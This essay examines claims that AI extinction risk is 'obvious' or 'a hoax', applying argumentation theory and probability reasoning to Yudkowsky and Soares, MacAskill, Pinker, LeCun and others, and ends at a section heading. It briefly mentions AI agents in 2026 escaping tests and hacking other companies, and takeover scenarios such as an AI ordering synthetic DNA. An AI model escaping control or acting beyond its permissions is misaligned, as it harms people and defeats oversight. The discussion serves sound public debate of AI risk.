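# Judging the claim that AI risk is too obvious to debate

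## What it means to call a policy question too obvious to debate

People who call a policy question too obvious to debate are saying that any reasonable person already knows the answer, and that arguing about it wastes time or does harm. People with opposite views about artificial intelligence (AI) often make this claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, everyone's death is "the obvious thing that would happen". On 14 September 2026 the American president, Donald Trump, posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported.

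A newcomer cannot tell from either sentence how good the speaker's reasons are, because both men sound certain and people can sound certain with or without evidence.

### Three meanings

"Too obvious to debate" can express three different claims, and speakers often run them together.

The speaker may mean that the answer is true and that people can easily see that it is. For example, a driver might point at a barrier across the road and say "the bridge is obviously closed", and a passenger who doubts it can look at the barrier.

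The speaker may instead mean that he has no duty to argue for his view. A defendant in an English or American criminal court is normally in this position, because the prosecution has to prove guilt. The rule covers guilty and innocent defendants alike, so the jury can't infer from it whether a defendant is telling the truth. Some people also have to give reasons even when they are right, as an accountant whose sums are all correct still has to show the auditor the books.

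Or the speaker may mean that nobody should be allowed to question the answer. A father who says at dinner "we are not going to discuss whether to sell the house" is setting a rule about what the family may say, whether or not he is right about the house.

Each of these positions needs its own defence, and defending one does not establish the others. Someone who says the answer is plain needs evidence about the subject. Someone who says he owes no argument has to explain why the duty to argue falls on somebody else, and someone who wants silence has to show what harm debate would do.

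In practice, people don't always keep these claims separate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI companies, comes close to making only the claim of plain truth, because he thinks the answer is clear but accepts that he has to give reasons for it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" and argues that even if a machine were superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it could annihilate the whole species. He says he has never seen the people who predict this explain it with any sophistication.

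The psychologist Steven Pinker is harder to classify, because he refused a public debate but kept arguing in print. He had called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", and in September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger seriously, challenged him to the debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that formal debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport that squeezes a complex issue into two sides and rewards the best put-down. The same letter set out arguments against the scenarios, and Alexander (2026) answered them in order in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker then replied with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

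Alexander's deeper complaint accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people who fear AI are paranoid and "should be laughed out of the room". Pinker denies making personal attacks. If the charge is fair, Pinker's conduct is an example of the third meaning, because it would help exclude those people from the debate.

Trump's word "hoax" also suggests that the question needs no debate. Someone who thinks a warning is a fraud sees little reason to answer it on its merits, and may think it wrong to give it a hearing at all. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump put fear of AI in the same class as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. Trump also offered something like a reason, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. That bears on the motives of the people giving the warning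 but doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

Speakers can also choose to present a claim as obvious. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, the institute's president, urges people who believe in the danger to speak of it without shame, because listeners are good at reading social cues. He writes that listeners are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker acts as if AI is "an obvious serious threat". Soares believes what he is saying, and stating a sincere belief plainly is not dishonest. But a listener who is persuaded by the speaker's manner has learned nothing new about the evidence.

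### The basic terms

A **standpoint** is a claim that someone makes and can be asked to defend. "The town should close the High Street to cars" is a standpoint. Someone who replies "Why should it?" is expressing doubt, but has not yet claimed that closing the street would be a mistake.

The **burden of proof** is the duty to give reasons for a standpoint when asked. Frans van Eemeren, Rob Grootendorst and Francesca Snoeck Henkemans make it one of ten rules for a reasonable discussion in the chapter *Fallacies (1)* of their 2002 textbook. They hold that whoever puts forward a standpoint must defend it on request, while someone who merely doubts it has nothing to prove. If one person proposes closing a street and the other replies that this would ruin the shops, there are two standpoints, and each person must defend their own. The rules describe people who want to settle a disagreement, and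 most public quarrels are not like that. Jones, Delf and colleagues, in *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments*, an adaptation for students, admit that the rules belong to a "utopian world" of calm and logical people. The rules are still useful for working out what a speaker has a duty to defend, even when nobody expects him to do so.

A **presumption** is the position that stands until someone gives enough reason against it. The textbook's example is a dispute over shorter working hours. Supporters demand that opponents show what harm the change would do, and opponents reply that people who want a far-reaching measure customarily have to show its benefits first. This reply appeals to a presumption in favour of the status quo. Van Eemeren and his co-authors accept such appeals for deciding who argues first, but not for excusing one side altogether when both have put forward standpoints.

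A claim is **self-evident** if anyone who adequately understands it is justified in believing it without further argument. For example, anyone who understands "If Ann is taller than Ben, then Ben is shorter than Ann" can justifiably believe it without measuring either of them. The everyday word "obvious" covers much more. It is obvious to someone at a window that it is raining, but someone in a cellar can understand "it is raining" without knowing whether it is true. A speaker makes an **appeal to self-evidence** when he presents a standpoint as so clear that it needs no defence, typically with a phrase like "it goes without saying". The textbook treats this as a fallacy, a way of evading the burden of proof, and warns that doubters may feel too overwhelmed to speak up.

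Two further terms concern what people may say, and the textbook illustrates them from family life. A man who announces that he is having the kitchen remodelled and will discuss the style and the layout, "but not whether it will be done", is treating the decision as sacrosanct. Someone who objects to the remark that Grandmother shouldn't have remarried, on the ground that one should not speak ill of the dead, is treating the criticism as taboo. Anyone can try this, but it has little force unless other people will back it up. So a **sacrosanct position**, as used here, is one that people in a given group expect to be punished socially for doubting, and a **taboo position** is one they expect to be punished for voicing. The punishment may be ridicule, lost friends or a lost job. The group matters because a remark that would end a conversation at Grandmother's funeral might go unnoticed among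 her neighbours.

The **Overton window** is the range of policies that people can propose in public without others dismissing them as extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton, who worked at a think tank in Michigan. In 1960, a politician who proposed banning smoking in every pub and restaurant would have looked like a crank. The window has since moved, and many countries now have the ban, with few politicians campaigning to end it. The window's position depends on what people will listen to, so whether a policy falls inside it doesn't tell us whether the policy is sensible.

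### Support and social pressure

Evidence may support a claim strongly or weakly, and in either case social pressure may or may not protect the claim from doubt.

| | Social pressure protects the claim | People can doubt the claim openly |
|---|---|---|
| **Well supported** | The Holocaust happened | Seat belts save lives |
| **Poorly supported** | Lysenko's theory of heredity, in Stalin's Soviet Union | Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s |

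Historians have documented the Nazi murder of some six million Jews from German records, physical remains and the testimony of survivors and perpetrators. People who deny it can expect disgrace in most Western countries and prosecution in Germany. That pressure neither adds to the evidence for the murders nor weakens it. When the writer David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt in London for calling him a Holocaust denier, English libel law put the burden of proof on the defence. Her lawyers and expert witnesses met that burden, and she won in 2000, which showed that people could defend a sacrosanct belief in detail when they had to.

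The claim that seat belts save lives doesn't need protection from debate. Anyone who openly doubts it risks, at worst, being corrected with crash statistics. People have argued for decades about whether the law should require drivers to wear seat belts, and those arguments have not weakened the evidence that belts work.

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by Stalin, taught that plants pass on to their offspring traits acquired from their surroundings, and he rejected the genetics that biologists elsewhere were building on. After the Soviet authorities made his doctrine official in 1948, geneticists who would not recant lost their posts. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and a critic of Lysenko, had already died in prison in 1943. This was state coercion, which goes well beyond social pressure, but the relevant effect is that colleagues' agreement was no longer a sign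 that the theory was sound.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale never came. Critics could attack the forecast without fear of arrest, and one of them, the economist Julian Simon, later won a well-known bet against Ehrlich on the price of metals. The book still sold in huge numbers. Open debate gives people a chance to find errors, but it does not stop them from believing those errors in the meantime. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) presents Ehrlich and Yudkowsky as the same kind of prophet. The comparison is a fair reason to ask for arguments but a weak reason to reject them, because Ehrlich's mistake about famine is not evidence about AI.

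Pressure can also work against a well-supported claim. Jones and colleagues give the example of someone who says "Only a fool would believe global warming is real". Where such remarks are common, people who accept the evidence may keep quiet.

The two questions are related in one way. People who fear punishment may state a view in public that differs from the one they hold in private, which the economist Timur Kuran named **preference falsification**. Where it is common, an outsider should give less weight to universal agreement, because he cannot know how many people would still agree if they could express doubt without fear of punishment. The belief may still be true, but he has to judge it by the direct evidence rather than by how many people agree.

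### AI risk, and the steps for judging a claim about it

**AI risk** here means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size. In 2023, many senior researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's position, quotes the statement and goes much further, saying that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work on neural networks that underlies today's AI, told a reporter that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*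 (Forlini, 2026).

Other writers use the phrase more loosely. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) begins with incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from tests and hacked other companies. It then turns to researchers' warnings of extinction. A reader can accept all the incidents and still think extinction is remote, as LeCun does. He attributes the hacks to badly designed test environments. This report therefore uses separate terms for harms on the scale of extinction. It also treats policies separately, because someone can accept that the danger is real and still reject the 2026 proposals to slow AI development. Some critics object to the way the question is framed. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and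 that its critics should dispute those terms before they dispute the probabilities.

Whether the speaker says "too obvious to doubt" or "too absurd to discuss", a reader can judge the remark by the same steps:

1. Find out exactly which claim the speaker is calling obvious or absurd.
2. Look for moves that close the question without answering it.
3. Decide who owes an argument, and for what.
4. Test whether the claim is self-evident, or whether a person could understand it fully and still need evidence.
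5. If someone says that a position is off-limits, find out who punishes people for voicing it, and how, and check this against the AI positions that people describe in that way.
6. Decide whether to debate the question, with whom and in what form.

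## Finding out which claim is being called obvious

"AI risk is obvious" can mean at least four different claims. A reader has to know which one the speaker means before judging whether it is obvious.

1. Possibility: advanced AI could cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size.
2. Serious risk: the probability of such a catastrophe is too high to ignore.
3. Forecast: catastrophe is the likely outcome if AI development carries on as it is.
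4. Policy: a particular measure, such as a worldwide ban on training more powerful systems, is the right response.

Anyone who makes the forecast must also accept that the risk is serious and that catastrophe is possible, but a person can accept both without making the forecast. The policy claim also depends on whether the measure would work and what its downsides would be.

Most homeowners think about fire in these terms without noticing. They accept that their house could burn down and think the chance is high enough to justify insurance. Very few expect it to happen, and fewer still move out. Suppose a neighbour points to a burnt-out house across the road and says "so obviously you should sell". He has good evidence that houses can burn, but he has offered none about how often they do or whether selling would help.

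People arguing about AI often jump from the escapes and hacks of summer 2026 to larger claims. Those incidents showed that AI agents can do damage their makers did not intend. That makes it easier to believe a catastrophe is possible, and may be a reason to think one more likely. But anyone who cites the incidents as proof that AI will probably kill everyone still has to explain why later, stronger systems would do so and why people would fail to stop them. If the claim is instead that governments must ban training, they have to explain why milder measures, such as better-secured tests, would not be enough.

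### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Yudkowsky's article in TIME, published on 29 March 2023, responded to an open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little.

He first writes that the "most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI, in anything like current circumstances, is that everyone on Earth dies. In the next sentence he calls that result obvious. The second claim is stronger, because "obvious" adds that people can easily see the answer. For example, a doctor may conclude after a week of tests that a patient most likely has a rare disease, without the diagnosis being obvious.

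Yudkowsky does give reasons. He argues that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI without such care would use the atoms in our bodies for something else. He expects humanity to lose to such an AI, as a ten-year-old would lose to the chess program Stockfish. He adds that people could not learn from a failed attempt, because the failure would kill them.

Some of these reasons support only weaker claims than the forecast. The chess comparison is about competing with an AI that is already hostile, so it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one. Yudkowsky also suggests that an AI could build artificial life forms by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. If that would work, it supports the claim that catastrophe is possible. The forecast depends mostly on his view that researchers don't know how to make an AI care about people and won't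 find out in time. That is a judgement about the state and progress of a research field, and other people who work on AI safety dispute it.

Yudkowsky had made a related claim a year earlier. He wrote in an ostensible April Fool's post that it was "obvious at this point" that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Checking that claim would require evidence about what researchers and governments will do, as well as about AI.

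The TIME forecast is also conditional. Yudkowsky allows that people could in principle survive making something much smarter than themselves, given preparation and new scientific insights. He treats the outcome as plain, but writes that the important thresholds "may not be obvious" and that nobody can calculate the timing.

Yudkowsky wants an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wants states to cap the computing power anyone may use for training, track every sale of GPUs (the chips used for training), and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. A person could accept his forecast and still reject this policy, for example because they expect countries to cheat. He gives part of the argument for the policy when he estimates that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years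 or more, far longer than a six-month pause. In a note added the next day, he invites readers to dispute the rest, writing that his frankness about the need for force "is intended to help honest arguers make that counterargument". People who cite him as proof that a shutdown is obviously right therefore claim more than he did.

Whether the policy seems reasonable also depends on how likely one thinks doom is. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter wrote that the policy makes sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99%, but is "absolutely insane" for those who put it below 20%, as the commenter did. The commenter also said they were frightened of advanced AI, so they accepted that the risk is serious but rejected both the forecast and the policy.

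### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title leaves out some conditions in the text, where they claim that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like current techniques and understanding to build artificial superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate easy predictions from hard ones in passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*. They write that predicting that someone will eventually do something the laws of physics allow is relatively easy, and predicting when is much harder. They don't know what the headlines about AI will be in two years or in ten. But they think that what happens to humanity if someone builds superintelligence soon can, "with enough background knowledge and careful reasoning, be an easy call".

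The distinction is a good one. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, praises the passage that draws it and quotes the book's example of a lottery ticket. Anyone can predict that a particular ticket will lose, even though nobody can name tomorrow's winning numbers. The distinction also explains the middle part of the book, a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement, states that the story "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. Finding flaws in the story therefore doesn't refute the easy call.

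Humanity's fate may not be as predictable as a lottery ticket's. We can predict that a ticket will lose because we can count the combinations, and that Stockfish will beat a child because it has beaten so many stronger players. Nobody can count the kinds of mind that training might produce, and there are no earlier superintelligences to study, so the authors have to rely on argument. They hold that training will give an AI preferences that nobody can predict in detail and that are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Their main comparison is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having offspring but produced people who use contraception. The outcome is easy to predict if nearly every possible set of preferences would be bad for us and developers have little influence over which set an AI gets, but the lottery is a poor guide if developers can influence this.

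The authors themselves say the call is easy only for people with the right background knowledge, which is a more modest claim than the TIME article's "obvious". Mowshowitz agrees with most of the book but would still put "probably" before "dies".

Several of the best-informed critics accept that the risk is serious but reject the forecast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the book's first two parts were the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but he was not persuaded of the book's thesis. The philosopher Will MacAskill wrote in a short review that the book disappointed him.

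Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered the review in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing in part that nobody can be much more than 90% confident in everything that has to go right if companies race to build superintelligence, which leaves a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill replied, correctly, that Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing for something much stronger. A 10% chance of ruin might justify drastic action, but it means that ruin probably won't happen. MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, which he called high but not extremely high. He asked how anyone could be so confident that present work on safety will fall short, even with help from AI systems of roughly human ability and the extra time gained by keeping those systems under control. In a conversation with Shlegeris, Bensinger said that agreement on issues such as monitoring computing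 power was far more important to MIRI than the exact size of the risk. If so, MIRI's supporters have less reason to insist on the forecast.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defends the book differently in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog had complained that the authors don't justify their near-certainty. Harms replies that they were arguing that everyone would die, not trying to make readers more than 90% sure of it. He calls the book a "101-level" introduction and thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. He says their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none.

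This reply is candid, but it gives up the idea that the book's readers should find the conclusion obvious. It also seems to conflict with *Resources for Introduction*, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that they wrote the book "to cover the entire core argument". One commenter under Harms's essay had hoped for at least a summary of what had made the authors so confident, but found reasons why superintelligence might cause extinction and no explanation of why it almost certainly would. Outsiders can give some weight to the authors' long experience, but they can't inspect it.

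Bentham's Bulldog and Harms disagree less about the comparison with evolution than they seem to. Bentham's Bulldog points out that developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead and train an AI for situations it has not yet met. Harms agrees that this difference is important and sees some hope in it. But he doubts that AI companies are taking advantage of it, or that anyone could train an AI to behave well around technologies that don't exist yet, just as evolution had no way of preparing people for condoms.

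Another dispute is over how many attempts humanity gets. Collier's *More Was Possible* complains of "premises that aren't fully explained", and the sudden leap in ability is probably one of them. In the Sable story, the leap comes from a fictional technique for running an AI on more chips at once. Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) objects that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a leap is likely, they should have argued for it, because this is where they disagree with moderates. If AI improves gradually instead, people might learn from weaker systems that misbehave. Harms answers in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed might teach us something, but would not give us experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. That is true, but the forecast depends heavily on how much the lessons from weaker systems would carry over, and nobody yet has the evidence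 to call the answer obvious.

### Multiplying the steps

An argument with several likely steps can feel obvious because the listener accepts each one, but all the steps together are less likely than any one alone. In this invented example, a forecaster divides a catastrophe scenario into four steps and estimates how likely each one is, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
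|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that is better than people at almost everything | 95% | 95% |
| The AI has dangerous goals that its makers did not intend | 80% | 76% |
| People fail to notice and correct this in time | 70% | 53% |
| The AI is able to kill almost everyone, and does | 60% | 32% |

The combined probability is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 0.32. Although each step is more likely than not, there is a 68% chance that at least one fails. On these figures, the forecaster can call the risk serious but can't call catastrophe the likely outcome, at least by this route. If the four steps were equally likely, each would have to be almost 99% likely for the conclusion to be 95% likely, and about 84% likely for the conclusion to be barely more likely than not.

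The wording of the claim determines which steps belong in the calculation. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" assumes that someone builds it, so the first row drops out and the result rises to 34%. Somebody who thinks that no one will ever build superintelligence can still agree with the book's title. Harms similarly says that its authors consider the title an easy call, but not the question of whether humanity will build such an AI soon.

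### When splitting a claim misleads

Yudkowsky distrusts this way of estimating. His example, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

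Yudkowsky finds three errors in estimates of this kind. First, forecasters fail to update. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than the forecaster believed at the start, so his chances at the fifth should go up. Second, people overlook other routes to the same result. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can lower an estimate by listing more stages, since even at 90% each, ten stages come to only 35%.

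Harms shows that the same trick can produce a high probability of doom. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year, which sounds like a cautious assumption. Over a hundred years, the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is then 63%.

Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. The blogger named five points at which humanity might escape and arrived at a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals. He gave a 70% chance that ordinary training would make AI safe enough and, if it didn't, another 70% chance that researchers would find something better in time. Together these imply a 91% chance of success. Harms objects that the blogger supports the second figure partly with methods that, by assumption, have already failed. A forecaster can check for this error by combining the two stages and asking whether 91% still looks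 right. If it doesn't, at least one of the separate figures was wrong.

Yudkowsky had called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) "ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defends the method, pointing out that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had looked for other routes without finding a plausible one. He concedes that it is hard to imagine fully how the world would look after several surprises. But businesses routinely estimate sales by working out what share of customers gets through each stage, and he says they do much better that way than by guessing the final figure. He also notes that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples of failure, which is little evidence for judging a method.

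The warning about multiplication applies when the conclusion needs every step and the speaker calls it obvious because each step is likely. Yudkowsky's warning applies when the forecaster has judged the later steps as though the earlier ones were still in doubt, has left out other routes to the conclusion, or has split the argument into more steps than the evidence can support. Both can apply to the same estimate. In the invented example, an AI that had already escaped correction might well be more capable than the forecaster first assumed. If that raises the last step from 60% to 85%, the total rises from 32% to 45%, which is a large correction but still leaves catastrophe by this route less likely than not.

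*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that lists of alternatives can mislead in the opposite direction. If someone names ten independent ways for AI to end in disaster and gives each a moderate-looking 20% probability, the chance that at least one happens is 89%. A reader should ask why each route deserves as much as 20%.

### "AI risk is obviously nonsense"

The opposite claim is ambiguous in the same way. The speaker may mean that catastrophe is impossible, too improbable to bother with, or not the likely outcome, or that the risk doesn't justify some policy. The forecast is fairly easy to dispute, because one or two weak steps in the argument may be enough to undermine it. Someone who accepts the invented figures above and sees no other route to catastrophe can say that AI probably won't destroy humanity.

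Calling the risk nonsense takes much more. To get a four-step argument below one chance in a thousand, a critic has to average about 18% or less at each step, and must also rule out other routes. A critic may have good reasons for such numbers, but should give them. Alexander thinks that chaining uncertain assumptions is a reasonable reply to the case for AI danger, but he finds it hard to get the chance of the full nightmare within a decade below 5–10%. That is his own judgement, and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a lower figure, 2.6%, with no time limit. But even 2.6% is far too high for "nonsense", and Harms reports that Bentham's Bulldog put another 8% on people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe.

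The dismissals in the first section have different targets. LeCun's "zero concerns" amounts to denying that the risk is serious. Marcus asks how a machine could kill every last human. If nobody can answer, the forecast of extinction looks weaker, but that would not prove extinction impossible, and a catastrophe of similar size could leave survivors. Trump's "hoax" doesn't settle any of the four claims.

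People who reject one policy can also reject everything associated with it. MacAskill describes a conversation with someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double the charitable money spent on AI safety. The potential donor had come to think that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that a stupid idea, and was annoyed to hear about it again. MacAskill guesses that the TIME article was a large part of the reason.

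Specialists also confuse these levels. MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important" in his review of the book, but Bensinger still took him for someone who was not very worried. Bensinger later explained that a person might use those words about a risk of one in 10,000. Shlegeris had understood MacAskill to mean something like 5%, which is 500 times as high. Asking MacAskill for a rough number would have cleared this up at the start.

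## Recognising moves that close a question

A speaker who calls a claim obvious may still be willing to argue for it, so a reader should check whether the speaker leaves others room to question it. The ten rules for reasonable discussion mentioned earlier come from pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst. They treat argument as a way to settle a disagreement on its merits, and they call a move a fallacy if it breaks one of the rules and so hinders a settlement.

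Two of the rules apply to claims of obviousness. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) gives their current wording. Under the freedom rule, people may not prevent each other from putting forward standpoints or questioning them. The obligation-to-defend rule imposes the burden of proof described earlier.

A person can break these rules and still be right. Such a move shows only that the speaker hasn't supported the claim, so readers have to look elsewhere for evidence.

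### Six moves to listen for

The first four moves below break the obligation-to-defend rule, and the last two break the freedom rule. The sentences about AI are invented, three for each side.

| Move | Typical wording | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the burden of proof | "You prove that it isn't so" | "AI is going to wipe us out. If you doubt it, prove that it won't." |
| Presenting the standpoint as self-evident | "It goes without saying" | "Anyone in their right mind can see that AI doom is science fiction." |
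| Guaranteeing it personally | "You can take it from me" | "Take it from me, these machines will never turn on us." |
| Wording it so that nothing could count against it | "By nature", "essentially" | "Superintelligence is by nature uncontrollable." |
| Declaring a standpoint taboo | "I refuse to discuss such matters" | "Nobody should be raising human extinction in a serious debate on AI." |
| Declaring a standpoint sacrosanct | "That is beyond discussion" | "We can discuss how to halt AI development, but not whether to." |

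A speaker can close a question by shifting the burden of proof onto anyone who doubts his claim. In 1981 a Dutch politician named Geertsma suggested that bank robberies had paid for recent protests by squatters and opponents of nuclear power. He admitted that he couldn't prove it, and added that "it's not my responsibility to find out". *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009) points out that it was his responsibility, because he had made the allegation. A doubter who accepts the burden has to defend the opposite claim, which she never made, and the speaker can treat her failure to prove it as a point in his favour.

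When a speaker presents a standpoint as self-evident, he implies that anyone who asks for reasons must be stupid. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels list more than twenty phrases that do this, from "that is crystal-clear" to "anyone in their right mind must agree with this". People with a good case use them too. A 1990 Dutch leaflet supporting smoking bans in public buildings said that smokers should not bother others, and added, "Everybody would agree with that."

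When a speaker personally guarantees a claim, the listener can't go on doubting it without also doubting the speaker's competence or honesty. In an interview published after his death in 2004, Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands declared "with the hand on the Bible" that he had never been a Nazi. In 2023 an archivist reported finding the prince's Nazi party membership card among his private papers. Listeners often have to rely on experts, and an AI researcher may reasonably mention her experience. But she breaks the rule if she offers only her word when someone asks for reasons.

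The fourth move is harder to notice. Suppose someone says that superintelligence is by nature uncontrollable, and a critic describes an extremely capable system that its makers do control. If the speaker replies that this isn't *real* superintelligence, no system could prove him wrong. A sceptic does the same if he says machines can't really think and then dismisses every impressive result as not real thinking. Both could avoid this by saying in advance what would count. Yudkowsky and Soares do so with the definition of superintelligence given earlier, because people could in principle find that a system met it and was still under control.

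Declaring a position taboo or sacrosanct does not show that the wider group treats it that way. Setting an agenda is different because it limits only one meeting. If a chairwoman says "today we are discussing electricity for data centres", people can still raise extinction at another meeting.

### How ordinary people judge these moves

Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels tested whether people with no training in argument theory share these standards. Participants read short invented dialogues and rated the last remark from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as neutral.

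In the main experiment on self-evidence, 32 students rated 48 dialogues. In twelve of them, one person stated a view, the other asked why, and the first answered with a stock phrase. For example, a speaker said the Dutch government should have done everything possible to save the aircraft maker Fokker and, when asked why, replied "That speaks for itself." These replies averaged 3.04 for reasonableness, against 4.68 for sound replies. The students thought them about as unreasonable as direct personal attacks, which averaged 3.18.

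The researchers used dialogues set in the home, in political debates and in scientific discussions. They later repeated the experiment with 47 students and half as many dialogues, and studied shifting the burden of proof in a separate experiment with 39 students.

| Average rating | At home | Political debate | Scientific discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to self-evidence, 32 students | 3.45 | 3.03 | 2.63 |
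| Appeal to self-evidence, 47 students | 3.54 | 2.17 | 2.72 |
| Shifting the burden of proof, 39 students | 2.52 | 2.01 | 2.58 |

Both groups of students were most forgiving of appeals to self-evidence made at home. The groups disagreed about whether such appeals were worse in politics or in science, so the difference between those two settings deserves little weight. Arguments about AI policy usually take place in politics or science, where the students were stricter.

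The 47 students also explained some of their ratings in writing, which helps show whether they objected to bad arguing or just to bad manners. In about 52% of their 301 explanations for the self-evidence dialogues, they said in effect that the speaker owed reasons ("A has to provide evidence"). They complained about rudeness in only about 5%, and the researchers could not interpret another 35%. Three other people thought aloud about a politician who defended a claim by saying he was absolutely convinced of it, and one of them said that "someone like that should be removed from the Senate".

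Barely a third of the students could state the rule, so people can evidently sense that something is wrong with "that's logical, isn't it?" without being able to say what. In the experiment on shifting the burden, about three-quarters of the people who gave reasons could state it, with remarks such as "Whoever alleges, has to prove". Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels suspect that those people picked up the words from the dialogues, where the speakers kept saying things like "you prove it".

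In a later study, 154 people gave appeals to self-evidence an even lower average rating, 2.06, and in a repeat, 83 students gave them 2.24. Each group rated only three such dialogues, mixed in with other material, so these figures don't show that people had become stricter since the first experiment.

That later study was mainly about personal guarantees. Participants accepted a florist's guarantee that a customer's bouquets would stay nicer in his van, but they rejected a manager's promise that the economy would pick up within a year. One explained that "he cannot manage the economy". Improper promises averaged 3.29 and improper appeals to trust 2.77, while the legitimate versions of both scored above 5. Likewise, an AI company can promise to publish its safety tests because it controls whether that happens, but nobody can make such a promise about how a system that does not yet exist will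 behave.

In a study of 38 secondary-school pupils, the pupils gave claims worded to escape criticism an average rating of 2.93, compared with 4.76 for replies in which the speaker qualified or withdrew the claim. The researchers distrust this result because the pupils seem to have guessed what the study was about. Two pupils changed the stereotypes in the dialogues, replacing "The French are hedonists" with "The Dutch are stingy".

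People also disliked attempts to forbid a view. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002), by the same team, describes an experiment with Dutch pupils, most of them 17 years old. In one dialogue, a speaker proposes that a university do more research on human cloning, and the other replies, "Shut up! For me, cloning of people is absolutely taboo." Such replies received an average rating of 2.79, against 5.14 for sound ones, according to van Eemeren and Garssen. Declaring a standpoint sacrosanct averaged 2.68, against 5.67.

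"Shut up!" is also rude, so the pupils might have marked it down for rudeness. The researchers tried to rule this out by making some of the sound replies rude as well, with openings such as "Are you out of your mind?" They also asked 24 people to explain their ratings of personal attacks. Of the answers they could interpret, 86% concerned the quality of the argument and 11% politeness. That is only indirectly reassuring, because those people were not explaining their ratings of taboos.

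### When the speaker has presumption on his side

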